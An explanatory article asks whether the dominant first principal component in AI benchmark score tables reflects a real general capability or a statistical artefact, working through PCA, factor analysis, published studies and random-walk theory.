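# Is the general-capability factor in AI benchmark scores real, or an artefact of principal component analysis?

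## What does it mean to say that benchmark scores reflect one general capability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as graduate-level science questions or bugs to fix in real software, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run each new AI model on many benchmarks, and the scores tend to be correlated. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and science too, although different people wrote those benchmarks to measure different things. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, condenses a table of such scores into a few numbers per model. On AI benchmarks, the first of these numbers usually accounts for half or more of the variation in scores.

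Many researchers read that number as the model's general capability. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses that name for it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks, finds one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance, and calls this "strong evidence" for a general capability. This reading is open to dispute. AI models build on earlier models, and when each row of a table builds on the row before it, PCA returns a dominant number even if the data contain nothing general.

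### The score matrix

A score matrix has one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is an invented one, with scores in percent:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 65 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 80 |

Real score matrices are larger and have many missing scores. The matrix in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of its cells contain scores.

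The mathematics scores above range over 60 points and the science scores over only 20. PCA finds the combinations of scores that vary most, so on the raw table mathematics would count for most simply because its scores are widely spread. The usual remedy is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. Mathematics has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 23.7, so Model A's score of 20 becomes −1.26. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, and the total variance equals the number of benchmarks, here 3. Standardising also lets us combine percentages with other kinds of score, such as the chess-style Elo ratings some leaderboards use.

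The correlation between two benchmarks measures how closely their standardised scores agree, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (in perfect agreement). In the invented table, mathematics correlates at 0.8 with both coding and science, and coding correlates at 0.7 with science. PCA on standardised scores needs only the correlation matrix, which is the square table of all these values, with 1s on the diagonal because each benchmark agrees perfectly with itself.

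### From correlations to a first component

Multiplying each model's three standardised scores by three weights and adding the results gives one number per model. PCA finds the weights that make this number vary most across models, provided the squares of the weights sum to 1. Otherwise, bigger weights could increase the variance without limit. The resulting weighted sum is the first component, and the weight it gives to a benchmark is that benchmark's loading. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks.

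Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) show in their review, *Principal component analysis*, that the best weights form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix scales every number in it by the same factor, called the eigenvalue, which is also the component's variance. Dividing the eigenvalue by the number of benchmarks gives the explained variance, the component's share of the total variance.

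For the invented table, the first component has loadings of 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57 and an eigenvalue of 2.53, so it explains 2.53 / 3, or 84%, of the variance. The five models score −1.47, −1.82, 0.36, 1.10 and 1.83 on it. Model B comes last even though it beats A at mathematics, because it trails A on the other two benchmarks. The second component has an eigenvalue of 0.30 (10%) and contrasts coding with science, which mainly separates Model D, the best coder but only average at science, from the rest. The third explains the remaining 6%.

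Used this way, PCA describes the data. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that it needs no assumptions about how the data are distributed, which is useful for summarising them compactly. It also means that every score matrix has a first component, whatever produced the scores, so only the component's size and loadings can be informative.

### Ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7

One case is simple enough to work by hand, and it shows where large first components come from. Suppose there are K benchmarks and every pair correlates at the same value r. Give all the benchmarks equal weight. Each row of the correlation matrix contains a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r, so multiplying the matrix by the equal weights turns every weight into itself times 1 + (K − 1)r. The proportions have not changed. Equal weights are therefore an eigenvector, and the eigenvalue is

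1 + (K − 1)r.

Any set of weights that sums to zero is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1 − r. *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* (O'Neill, 2021) proves both results for a wider class of matrices. With ten benchmarks and r = 0.7, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. The total variance is 10, so the first component explains 73% of it, and each of the other nine explains 3%.

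Dividing the formula by K gives an explained variance of r + (1 − r)/K, which approaches r as the number of benchmarks grows. So the reported percentage is more or less the typical correlation between benchmarks in another form. Ten benchmarks need to correlate at only about 0.44 for one component to explain half the variance. Real correlations are unequal, but if r is their average, the formula still gives a lower bound on the first eigenvalue, and often a close estimate. For seven models released between April and September 2024 and scored on four benchmarks, Krakauer reports an average correlation of 0.73. The formula gives 3.19 out of 4, or 80%, which matches his PCA result.

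Psychologists found this pattern long before there were AI models. Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), tabulated the correlations between six measures taken on pupils at one school: classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two musical pitches apart. All 15 correlations were positive, from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. Their average is 0.61, so a first component would explain at least 68% of the variance. Psychologists now call this pattern of all-positive correlations a positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether there is one function or several, which has been the subject of much of the later debate. His successors call the common factor g, for general intelligence.

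When the correlations between benchmarks are all positive (a positive manifold), the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the first component weights every benchmark in the same direction. Epoch AI lists weights from 0.19, for a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 0.30, for graduate-level science questions. If the correlations are all positive, the shared sign of these weights adds no evidence for a general capability beyond the correlations themselves.

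### Factor analysis and parallel analysis

A principal component absorbs whatever varies, including what is peculiar to one benchmark: a quirk in the answer format, say, or a topic that some developers happened to train on. Factor analysis starts from a model of how the scores arise. In its simplest version each standardised score is the sum of two parts:

score = loading × general factor + remainder.

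If benchmark scores reflect one general capability, each score combines a general factor, which is a single unobserved quantity that differs from model to model, with a remainder specific to that benchmark. The remainder is uncorrelated with the factor and with the remainders of other benchmarks. When scores are standardised, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. The square of a loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which analyses 60 models on 44 tasks with several factors at once, uses the standard terms communality for the shared part of the variance and uniqueness for the rest.

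If ten benchmarks all correlate at 0.7, each must have a factor loading of about 0.84, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. The factor then accounts for 70% of the total variance, compared with 73% for the first principal component. The extra three points come from variance specific to individual benchmarks, which PCA partly includes in the component. With only three benchmarks at the same correlation, the gap widens to ten points, 80% against 70%.

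(The word "loading" covers two scales here. A PCA weight of 0.32 on each of ten benchmarks is as large as equal weights can be, since the squares must sum to 1, while a factor loading in a model like the one above is a correlation between benchmark and factor and can approach 1. Epoch AI's 0.30 is a high value on the first scale and would be a low one on the second.)

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the social sciences favour models of this kind over PCA for explaining common causes, and suspects that PCA ties its estimates too closely to the particular benchmarks in the table. A factor model also has the advantage that it can turn out to be wrong. Three benchmarks are too few to test it, because three loadings can reproduce the three correlations of the invented table exactly. With ten benchmarks, ten loadings have to reproduce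 45 correlations, and they may fail. But a good fit shows only that the correlations have the form that one common factor would produce, not how they came to have it.

Principal component analysis and factor analysis report percentages of different quantities. For one leaderboard, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the total variance and the leading factor accounts for 74.5% of the common variance, the part that benchmarks share. The 74.5% comes from a model with three factors. In a model with a single factor, that share is 100% by construction, however weakly the benchmarks correlate.

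How many components or factors to keep is a separate decision. Columns of random numbers correlate slightly by chance, so some eigenvalues exceed 1 even when the data have no underlying structure. Parallel analysis accounts for this by computing the eigenvalues of many random tables of the same shape as the real one. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, a simulation study of such rules, uses 100 tables. A component is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds the average, or more strictly the 95th percentile, of the corresponding random eigenvalues. On Zhu's 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91 against 1.57, so only the first component is kept.

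By that standard the result is overwhelming. The standard, though, is a table whose rows have nothing to do with one another.

### The rival explanation

A random walk is a sequence in which each value is the previous value plus an independent random step. Suppose each new AI model starts from the data, code and methods of the last, and its developers make changes that help or hurt on each benchmark separately. The scores then roughly follow a random walk, with no common ability connecting the benchmarks. After many steps, the late models' scores differ greatly from the early ones', and a weighted sum that separates early from late will capture much of the variance in the table. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk with far more columns than steps, the first component takes about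 60% of the variance. If the steps also tend in one direction (drift), the first component of a long enough walk picks out that direction, which for benchmarks would be improvement over time. A component that arises from this dependence between successive rows is a spurious factor. Parallel analysis does not guard against it, because the random tables it uses for comparison have independent rows. Factor analysis does not either, because it works from the correlation matrix, which is the same whatever order the rows are in.

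### Three things "the factor is real" can mean

People who disagree about the general factor are often defending different claims.

The most modest claim is that one number summarises the scores well. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance, weights all nine measurements in the same direction, and measures overall size. We can sort the teeth by size, and predict a tooth's width fairly well from its length, without knowing why the measurements increase together. A capability score for AI models can be real in the same sense. Explained variance is direct evidence on this claim, and the random walk is no objection to it, because the first component can summarise a random walk too.

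A stronger claim is that scores would still rise and fall together across benchmarks if many teams built models from scratch, each with its own data and methods and no knowledge of the others' work. The pupils Spearman studied were separate individuals, whereas AI models are, in Krakauer's words, "not independent draws from a distribution but temporally ordered optimizations". He adds that they learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that laboratories optimise for benchmarks they already know. If the correlations come only from this shared history, the factor describes how the industry happened to develop, and there is no reason to expect it in models built independently.

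The strongest interpretation is that one underlying ability causes the correlations. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a capacity that produces the regularity. One can accept the first without accepting the second. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* draws the same contrast by calling a factor "reflective" if it causes test performance and "formative" if it results from it. The dispute began soon after Spearman's paper. *A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, quotes Spearman's critic Thomson, who called the general factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

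Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. This makes it hard to infer a common cause from the persistence of the positive manifold, because independent teams selling to the same customers might keep producing one without any common ability behind it. The two worlds also differ in what a developer can expect from the next round of training, since improving a model's mathematics would also improve its legal reasoning in the deep world, but legal reasoning would need separate work in the contingent one.

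Each of these claims needs evidence that the weaker claims do not. The later sections test them in this order, starting with how much of the variation a single component explains.

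## How much of the variation in benchmark scores does one component explain?

Published estimates range from about half to 85% of the variation, and some studies report three or eight abilities instead of one dominant factor. The disagreement comes from the choice of method and from which models and benchmarks the researchers include in the score matrix.

### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is the first analysis of this kind on language models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. It covers 29 models released between May 2020 and January 2023, and 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of language tests that ranges from summarising news articles to school mathematics. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a rule that weighs fit against simplicity, Burnell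 and colleagues chose three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. These factors account for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively. Burnell and colleagues conclude that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

The largest factor's 33% share depends on a step called rotation, so it isn't necessarily evidence against a general capability. A model with several factors has many equally good solutions, because replacing the factors with mixtures of them and adjusting the loadings to match gives exactly the same correlations. Analysts usually pick the solution in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, since that is the easiest to interpret.

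Suppose there are five mathematics benchmarks and five language benchmarks. In one solution, a general factor has a loading of 0.8 on all ten and accounts for 64% of the variance, while a second factor, with loadings of 0.4 on mathematics and −0.4 on language, accounts for 16%. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees gives a mathematics factor, with loadings of 0.85 on mathematics and 0.28 on language, and a language factor with those loadings reversed. Each now accounts for 40% of the variance, so neither is dominant, although the correlations between the benchmarks are the same.

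The average correlation is a better basis for comparison because rotation does not change it. If K tasks have an average correlation of r, the first principal component explains at least r + (1 − r)/K of the variance. In this score matrix, the average is 0.56 over 27 tasks, so the first component explains at least 57%. A paper could have reported the same data as showing one dominant component.

The way the factors relate to training is better evidence for separate abilities. Instruction tuning, further training to follow users' instructions, correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor. A single score per model could not capture both relationships. But 29 models is a small sample for fitting three factors to 27 tasks, and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on a standard index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is a common threshold. A Bayesian analysis, which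 works better with small samples, also gave three factors.

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion using scores for 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The average correlation between 22 subtests was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. One factor also accounted for 85% of the variance among 88 models on the ten tests of GLUE, an older suite. Parallel analysis of the larger dataset supported two factors, but Ilić kept one because the two correlated at 0.8 and the second added less than two percentage points to the variance explained.

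Ilić also checked whether the factor depends on the choice of tests, by drawing two non-overlapping sets of ten tests, extracting a factor from each, and correlating the models' scores on the two factors. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.99. A high correlation was to be expected, because most of the tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to virology. Three tests from outside MMLU stayed in the main analysis. Two had loadings above 0.9, but the factor accounted for only 32% of the variance in scores on the third, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

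The version that Ilić published with Gilles Gignac in 2024 is in effect a different study. It uses 591 models from a pool of 3,862, after removing near-duplicates, and regroups the questions into 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Correlations between the tests average 0.73. The general factor accounts for 66% of the variance in a bifactor model, where every test loads on a general factor and some also load on a narrower one, here for knowledge and reading. A first principal component of the same table would explain at least 75%. So about half of the fall from 85% to 66% comes from the new selection of models and tests, and the rest from attributing some of the shared variance to a narrower factor. A model with only the general factor fitted badly, as did the model Ilić and Gignac had originally planned to test, which had four separate abilities under a general one.

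Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used PCA to predict how models would do on complex tasks without training new models at many sizes. Their scores cover 77 base models (models before instruction tuning) on eight benchmarks. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explain about 97%. The models belong to 21 families, each built by one developer to a common recipe at different sizes. Within a family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. A general factor should behave like this, but the pattern should also appear in any average of benchmarks that all improve with scale.

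### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The lowest figure for a single component, about half of the variance, comes from a PCA that Epoch AI ran on newer models and more varied tests. It used the data behind Epoch's capability index, keeping only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Besides mathematics and coding, these benchmarks include understanding videos, operating a computer and building factories in a video game. A second component, which mostly separates Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's, is borderline significant in a parallel analysis. The rest are no larger than expected from noise.

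In a separate analysis, Epoch AI computed rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks, ignoring the gaps between their scores. The median across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If each field had its own independent ability, the median for different categories should be far below the median for the same category. (The methods notes on the same page give 15 benchmarks and swap the 0.79 and 0.68, apparently by mistake.)

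A typical correlation of 0.73 would normally go with a first component above 70%, so the PCA result of about half is surprisingly low. The gap may arise because the two analyses select different benchmarks and models, and because a rank correlation can be perfect even when the relationship between two scores is curved. The correlations are also imprecise, since some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, swapping first with second and third with fourth in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8.

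The 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes from a one-factor model of scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The loadings run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that also top Epoch AI's list. Even the benchmark with the lowest loading shares 59% of its variance with the factor.

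The paper then reports how ten models did on three tests that psychologists use on people. One is Raven's matrices, which involves working out the missing piece of a pattern. Another involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty ones, and the third is a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The models' average score on these tests correlates at 0.86 with their average on 11 ordinary benchmarks, so the factor extends to tasks designed without AI products in mind. However, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlate with the benchmark average at only 0.09. On those puzzles, Qwen3-VL-235B, a model with downloadable weights, solved 49%, while GPT-5 solved 28%. With only ten models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so it only hints that visual puzzles lie outside the general factor.

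Maimon and colleagues report the most factors, eight for their 60 models and 44 tasks, with labels such as long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. They rotated the factors, so, as with Burnell and colleagues' three factors, each factor's share of the variance would not show whether one component dominates. They chose eight by keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aiming to explain 85% of the variance in total. The eigenvalue criterion is lenient, since even a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns has a largest eigenvalue a little over 3. However, the factors barely changed when the team left out single tasks, which would be surprising if most of the factors were noise.

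| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Factor analysis, three rotated factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić, 2023 preprint | 1,232 | 22 leaderboard subtests | Factor analysis, one factor | 85% |
| Ilić, 2023 preprint | 88 | 10 GLUE tests | Factor analysis, one factor | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 regrouped tests | Bifactor model | 66% for the general factor |
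| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | PCA | Nearly 80% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, eight rotated factors | 85% as the target for all eight |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | PCA after filling gaps | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis, one factor | 75% |

### Why the percentages differ

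One component explains more of the variation when the benchmarks are more alike. It explained 85% across Ilić's 22 subtests, which were nearly all multiple-choice, and about half across Epoch AI's mixture of text, image and computer-use benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac accept that their own figure may be somewhat too high because none of their 12 tests involved spatial ability. There is no neutral list of benchmarks to settle the matter, since anyone can raise the percentage by adding another exam or lower it by adding a task unlike the others.

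The range of models matters as much. The ten benchmarks from the previous section all correlate at 0.7 because a general factor accounts for 70% of the variance in each. If we keep only a group of models whose general capability has half the standard deviation, the variance due to the factor falls to a quarter, from 0.7 to 0.175, while the variance specific to each benchmark stays at 0.3. The correlation drops to 0.175 / 0.475, or 0.37, and the first component explains 43% of the variance instead of 73%, even though the benchmarks depend on the factor exactly as before.

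Real score tables differ widely in the range of models they cover. The models Ruan and colleagues studied have from 70 million to 180 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Epoch AI points out that scores on one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any two benchmarks will rank models that far apart in the same order. Another of its benchmarks covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its ranking to differ from those of other benchmarks. A high explained variance may therefore show little more than that the table includes both very weak and very strong models.

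Most published analyses use total scores, which correlate far more strongly than answers to single questions. Suppose 12 tests have 300 questions each, and any two questions correlate at 0.1, whether or not they belong to the same test. Adding up the answers averages out differences specific to individual questions, so the totals of any two tests correlate at 300 × 0.1 / (1 + 299 × 0.1), which is 0.97. For the same models and questions, the first component then explains 97% of the variance in the totals but only 10% of the variance in the answers.

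According to Ilić and Gignac, people's scores on different tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Both figures are well below those for AI models. But their AI tests had a median of 300 questions, more than people can answer without tiring. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.73 across all the tests. Test length explains part, but not all, of the gap between models and people.

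Standardising has a smaller effect. The first component explains 84% of the variance in the five invented models' standardised scores and 90% in their raw scores, where its loading is 0.83 on mathematics and 0.23 on science.

Finally, a benchmark that is too hard or too easy for the models in the table cannot correlate much with other benchmarks. The scores that Ruan and colleagues list show both problems. The smallest Pythia model scores 27% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and the largest scores 70%. MMLU is too hard to separate them, and both score between 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. HellaSwag is almost too easy for the models at the top of the range. Llama-3 70B beats Llama-2 70B by less than one point on it, but by nine points on MMLU. The two benchmarks might therefore correlate weakly within either group of models even if both reflect the same general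 factor. To avoid tests that were too hard, Ilić dropped subtests on which too many models scored near chance.

Saturation can also create a factor. Maimon and colleagues found that easy tasks, on which most models do well, loaded on the first factor, while harder tasks formed separate factors. The easy tasks may have grouped together because their difficulty is similar as much as because they require a shared skill.

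### How filling gaps can strengthen a factor

Standard PCA needs a complete table of scores, but nobody tests every model on every benchmark. Researchers therefore fill the gaps with estimates (imputation), and some imputation methods favour the conclusion that one component is enough to explain the scores.

Ruan and colleagues use PCA to fill in missing benchmark scores. They start with an average score in each gap, run a PCA, replace the inserted values with the first component's predictions, and repeat until the values settle. The inserted scores therefore fit the first component perfectly, but this hardly affects their results because less than 1% of the scores were missing.

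Epoch AI has sparser data. It estimates each missing score by finding the five models with the most similar results on other benchmarks and averaging their scores, with more weight on the closest matches. The averaging uses a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Although this is a sensible way to guess a score, it assumes what the PCA is supposed to test, that models with similar results elsewhere will have similar results here. If a model is unusually bad at one benchmark for its general level and that score is missing, the weakness will not show up in the estimate.

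In a rough calculation, filling in missing scores alone raises the share of variance that the first component explains by 11 percentage points. The calculation starts with ten benchmarks that each have a loading of 0.7 on a general factor, so every pair correlates at 0.49 and the first component explains 54% of the variance. Half of the scores are then deleted at random, and each is replaced with the average of five models that have exactly the same general capability. Averaging preserves the general part of the score but mostly cancels the specific parts, whose variance falls from 0.51 to about 0.10 in the filled-in scores. With original and filled-in scores combined, each benchmark's total variance drops from 1 to 0.796, while the covariance between benchmarks (the shared variation, before any rescaling) remains 0.49. The correlation rises to 0.49 / 0.796, or 0.62, and the first component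 explains 65%.

Real matches are never that good, and a poor match weakens the correlations instead of strengthening them. Filling every gap with the benchmark's average, as Ilić did for the 0.02% of leaderboard scores that were missing, also weakens correlations. So the direction of the error depends on the method, and for Epoch AI's data its size is unclear. A fair parallel analysis would delete the same cells from the random tables and fill them in the same way, so that both sides of the comparison are distorted alike. If imputation did inflate Epoch AI's result, the true share is below a half, which is even further from the other studies' results.

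### Every model counts as a separate case

All of these studies borrow their methods from research on people and treat each model as a person taking the tests. In a preprint, Ilić lists the models under the heading "Participants" and notes that the sample of 1,232 exceeds the usual size for a factor analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* likewise requires more than 100 models per benchmark. Such rules assume that the cases are unrelated, but of the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, OpenAI had made nine and Cohere eight, and several of these were successive versions or different sizes of the same product.

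Some researchers remove the most obvious repetition. Ilić and Gignac drop near-duplicates, and Epoch AI merges a model's different reasoning settings into one row. But a model and its successor still count as two cases, and no factor model or PCA in the table includes release date.

Two checks by Maimon and colleagues suggest that this matters. In the first, they left out 20 models, one at a time, and reconstructed each model's full set of scores from its results on 12 tasks. The mean squared error was 0.095, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. In the second, they fitted the factors to earlier models only and reconstructed the newest 8 to 12, with an error between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpret the increase as movement within a largely stable set of skills. Part of it may be ordinary extrapolation, since the newer models lie towards the edge of the range. But leaving out one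 model usually keeps its close relatives in the table, while leaving out all the newest models together removes many of those relatives too.

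## Why does PCA find a dominant component in a random walk?

In a random walk, each score is the sum of all the steps so far. Models that are close together in the sequence share most of those steps, so they have similar scores on every benchmark, while the first and last models share very few. This pattern alone is enough for PCA to find a large component, and we can calculate its size in advance. In the next section, we examine whether AI models' scores behave like a random walk.

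### Counting shared steps

Take n models in order of release, scored on K benchmarks. Each row of scores is the previous row plus a row of independent random steps that average zero. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein write this as

S X = R,

where X is the score matrix and R contains the steps. S is a square table with 1s on the diagonal and −1s just below it, so multiplying by S subtracts from each row the row before it. Solving for the scores gives X = S⁻¹R. The inverse S⁻¹ has 1s everywhere on and below the diagonal, which is a compact way to express that each row of scores is the sum of all the steps up to that point.

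PCA usually starts from a table that compares benchmarks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein instead use XXᵀ, a table that compares models. The entry for two models is the product of their scores on each benchmark, summed over all benchmarks. Both tables have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so they give the same explained variance. Each eigenvector of XXᵀ gives the models' scores on one component, up to a change of scale.

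Comparing models removes almost all of the randomness when there are many more benchmarks than models. We scale the steps so that the squares in each row of R sum to 1 on average. When two independent rows of steps are multiplied entry by entry, the products are positive about as often as negative, so their sum is close to zero. The similarity between two models is therefore about equal to the number of steps they share. For example, the third and tenth models share the first three steps, so their similarity is about 3.

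PCA measures variation around the mean, so the last step is to subtract each benchmark's average score. For four models, the similarities become:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| Model 2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Model 3 | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Model 4 | −0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Neighbouring points in the walk resemble each other, and the two ends are opposites. No random numbers remain in the table, so with enough benchmarks, every walk of this length has the same components, of the same size. Only the loadings depend on the particular steps in the walk.

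### Why the components are cosine waves

The eigenvectors are easiest to find from the inverse of this table, which has the same eigenvectors but turns each eigenvalue into its reciprocal. (Subtracting the means rules out an ordinary inverse, but a generalised one works just as well here.) Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, show that this inverse is very simple. It has 2s on the diagonal, apart from a 1 at each end, −1s next to the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a sequence u₁, u₂, …, uₙ by it replaces each term, except the first and last, with

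2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁.

In an eigenvector, this has to equal the same multiple of uₜ at every point. Cosine waves have that property, because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b. If uₜ is cos a and successive terms are an angle b apart, the expression equals (2 − 2 cos b) uₜ. The 1s at the two ends rule out all waves except those that level off at the beginning and end of the sequence. These are

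uₜ = cos(πk(t − ½)/n),

where k is a whole number from 1 to n − 1. The first component completes half a cycle over the sequence, the second a full cycle, the third one and a half cycles, and so on.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the waves differently. For a long walk, their table is close to a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. The eigenvectors of such matrices are always waves. This argument is only approximate for short walks, but Onatski and Wang's supplement to *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021), a paper on economic data, proves that the cosines are exact at any length.

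The wave for component k has the eigenvalue 1/(2 − 2 cos(πk/n)). With four models, the first component takes the values 0.92, 0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, and its eigenvalue is 1.71. The diagonal of the table above sums to 2.5, which is the total variance, so the first component explains 68% of the variance.

### From 61% to 44%

For a small angle x, cos x is approximately 1 − x²/2. In a long walk, the eigenvalue of component k is therefore about n²/(π²k²). Moore and Ahmed calculate the total variance as (n² − 1)/6, or about n²/6. Dividing one by the other cancels the length of the walk and leaves an explained variance of

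6/(π²k²).

In a long random walk, the first component explains 60.8% of the variance, the second 15.2% and the third 6.8%. The first two together explain 76%, although both papers round this to 80%. With only 20 models, the exact figure for the first component is similar, at 61.1%.

(Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein divide by n(n + 1)/2, which is the total variation around the starting point instead of the mean. The shares would then add up to only a third. They rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the correct formula.)

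In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found shares of variance very close to the formula's values. The match was also close when they gave the steps random correlations across 1,000 dimensions. The result does require the steps to vary in many more independent directions than there are steps. If a single ability drove every benchmark, all the steps would lie along one line, the products of different rows would no longer cancel, and the first component would explain nearly all the variance.

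The 61% can also be derived from the continuous version of the random walk, in which the steps become infinitely small and frequent. *Karhunen-Loève expansions of mean-centered Wiener processes* covers this version. With its mean subtracted, the walk is a sum of the same cosine waves, each multiplied by an independent random number and divided by its k. The first wave therefore accounts for about 61% of the expected variance in each benchmark's scores. This wave has the same shape in every benchmark and differs only in its random multiplier, so one component can account for it in all of them.

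These figures are for raw scores, whereas most analyses of AI benchmarks standardise them. Onatski and Wang's supplement shows that the waves survive standardising, but the shares change. The first component's share becomes the average value of

η₁² / (η₁² + η₂²/4 + η₃²/9 + …),

where each η is an independent draw from a normal distribution. Evaluating this numerically, and doing the same for the next two components, gives the right-hand column below.

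| Component | Raw scores | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.8% | 44% |
| Second | 15.2% | 18% |
| Third | 6.8% | 9% |

The first component's share falls because the benchmarks whose scores moved furthest over the sequence tend to have the strongest first wave, and standardising shrinks them to the same size as the others. Published shares for AI benchmarks range from about half to 85%. A long random walk without drift would therefore typically give a share below all of these, and far below the highest.

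### What the waves look like

A component's sign is arbitrary, so we can draw the first wave as a steady rise from the earliest model to the latest. Plotted against release date, it would look like smooth improvement, even though the steps average zero and the models are not getting better overall. The second wave puts the early and late models on one side and the middle ones on the other, as if the field had changed direction halfway through. Onatski and Wang warn that researchers may mistake such waves in economic data for real cycles.

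Plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose horizontal and vertical positions both follow waves. For the first two components, the curve is a parabola, because cos 2a = 2 cos² a − 1. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's simulated walk follows these curves so closely that the difference is generally smaller than the width of the plotted lines. A smooth pattern in a plot of components is therefore not evidence that the data have a simple cause.

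### Walks with only a few benchmarks

The derivation assumes more benchmarks than models, while real score matrices usually have more models than benchmarks, so the random steps cancel less completely. Moore and Ahmed simulated walks with different numbers of steps and dimensions. The first component's average share was very similar to the 61% for infinitely many dimensions, whatever the length of the walk, but the share varied more between walks when there were fewer dimensions. For a table with ten benchmarks, the formula gives a typical value, and any particular walk could be well above or below it. Adding models would not narrow this range, which depends on the number of benchmarks.

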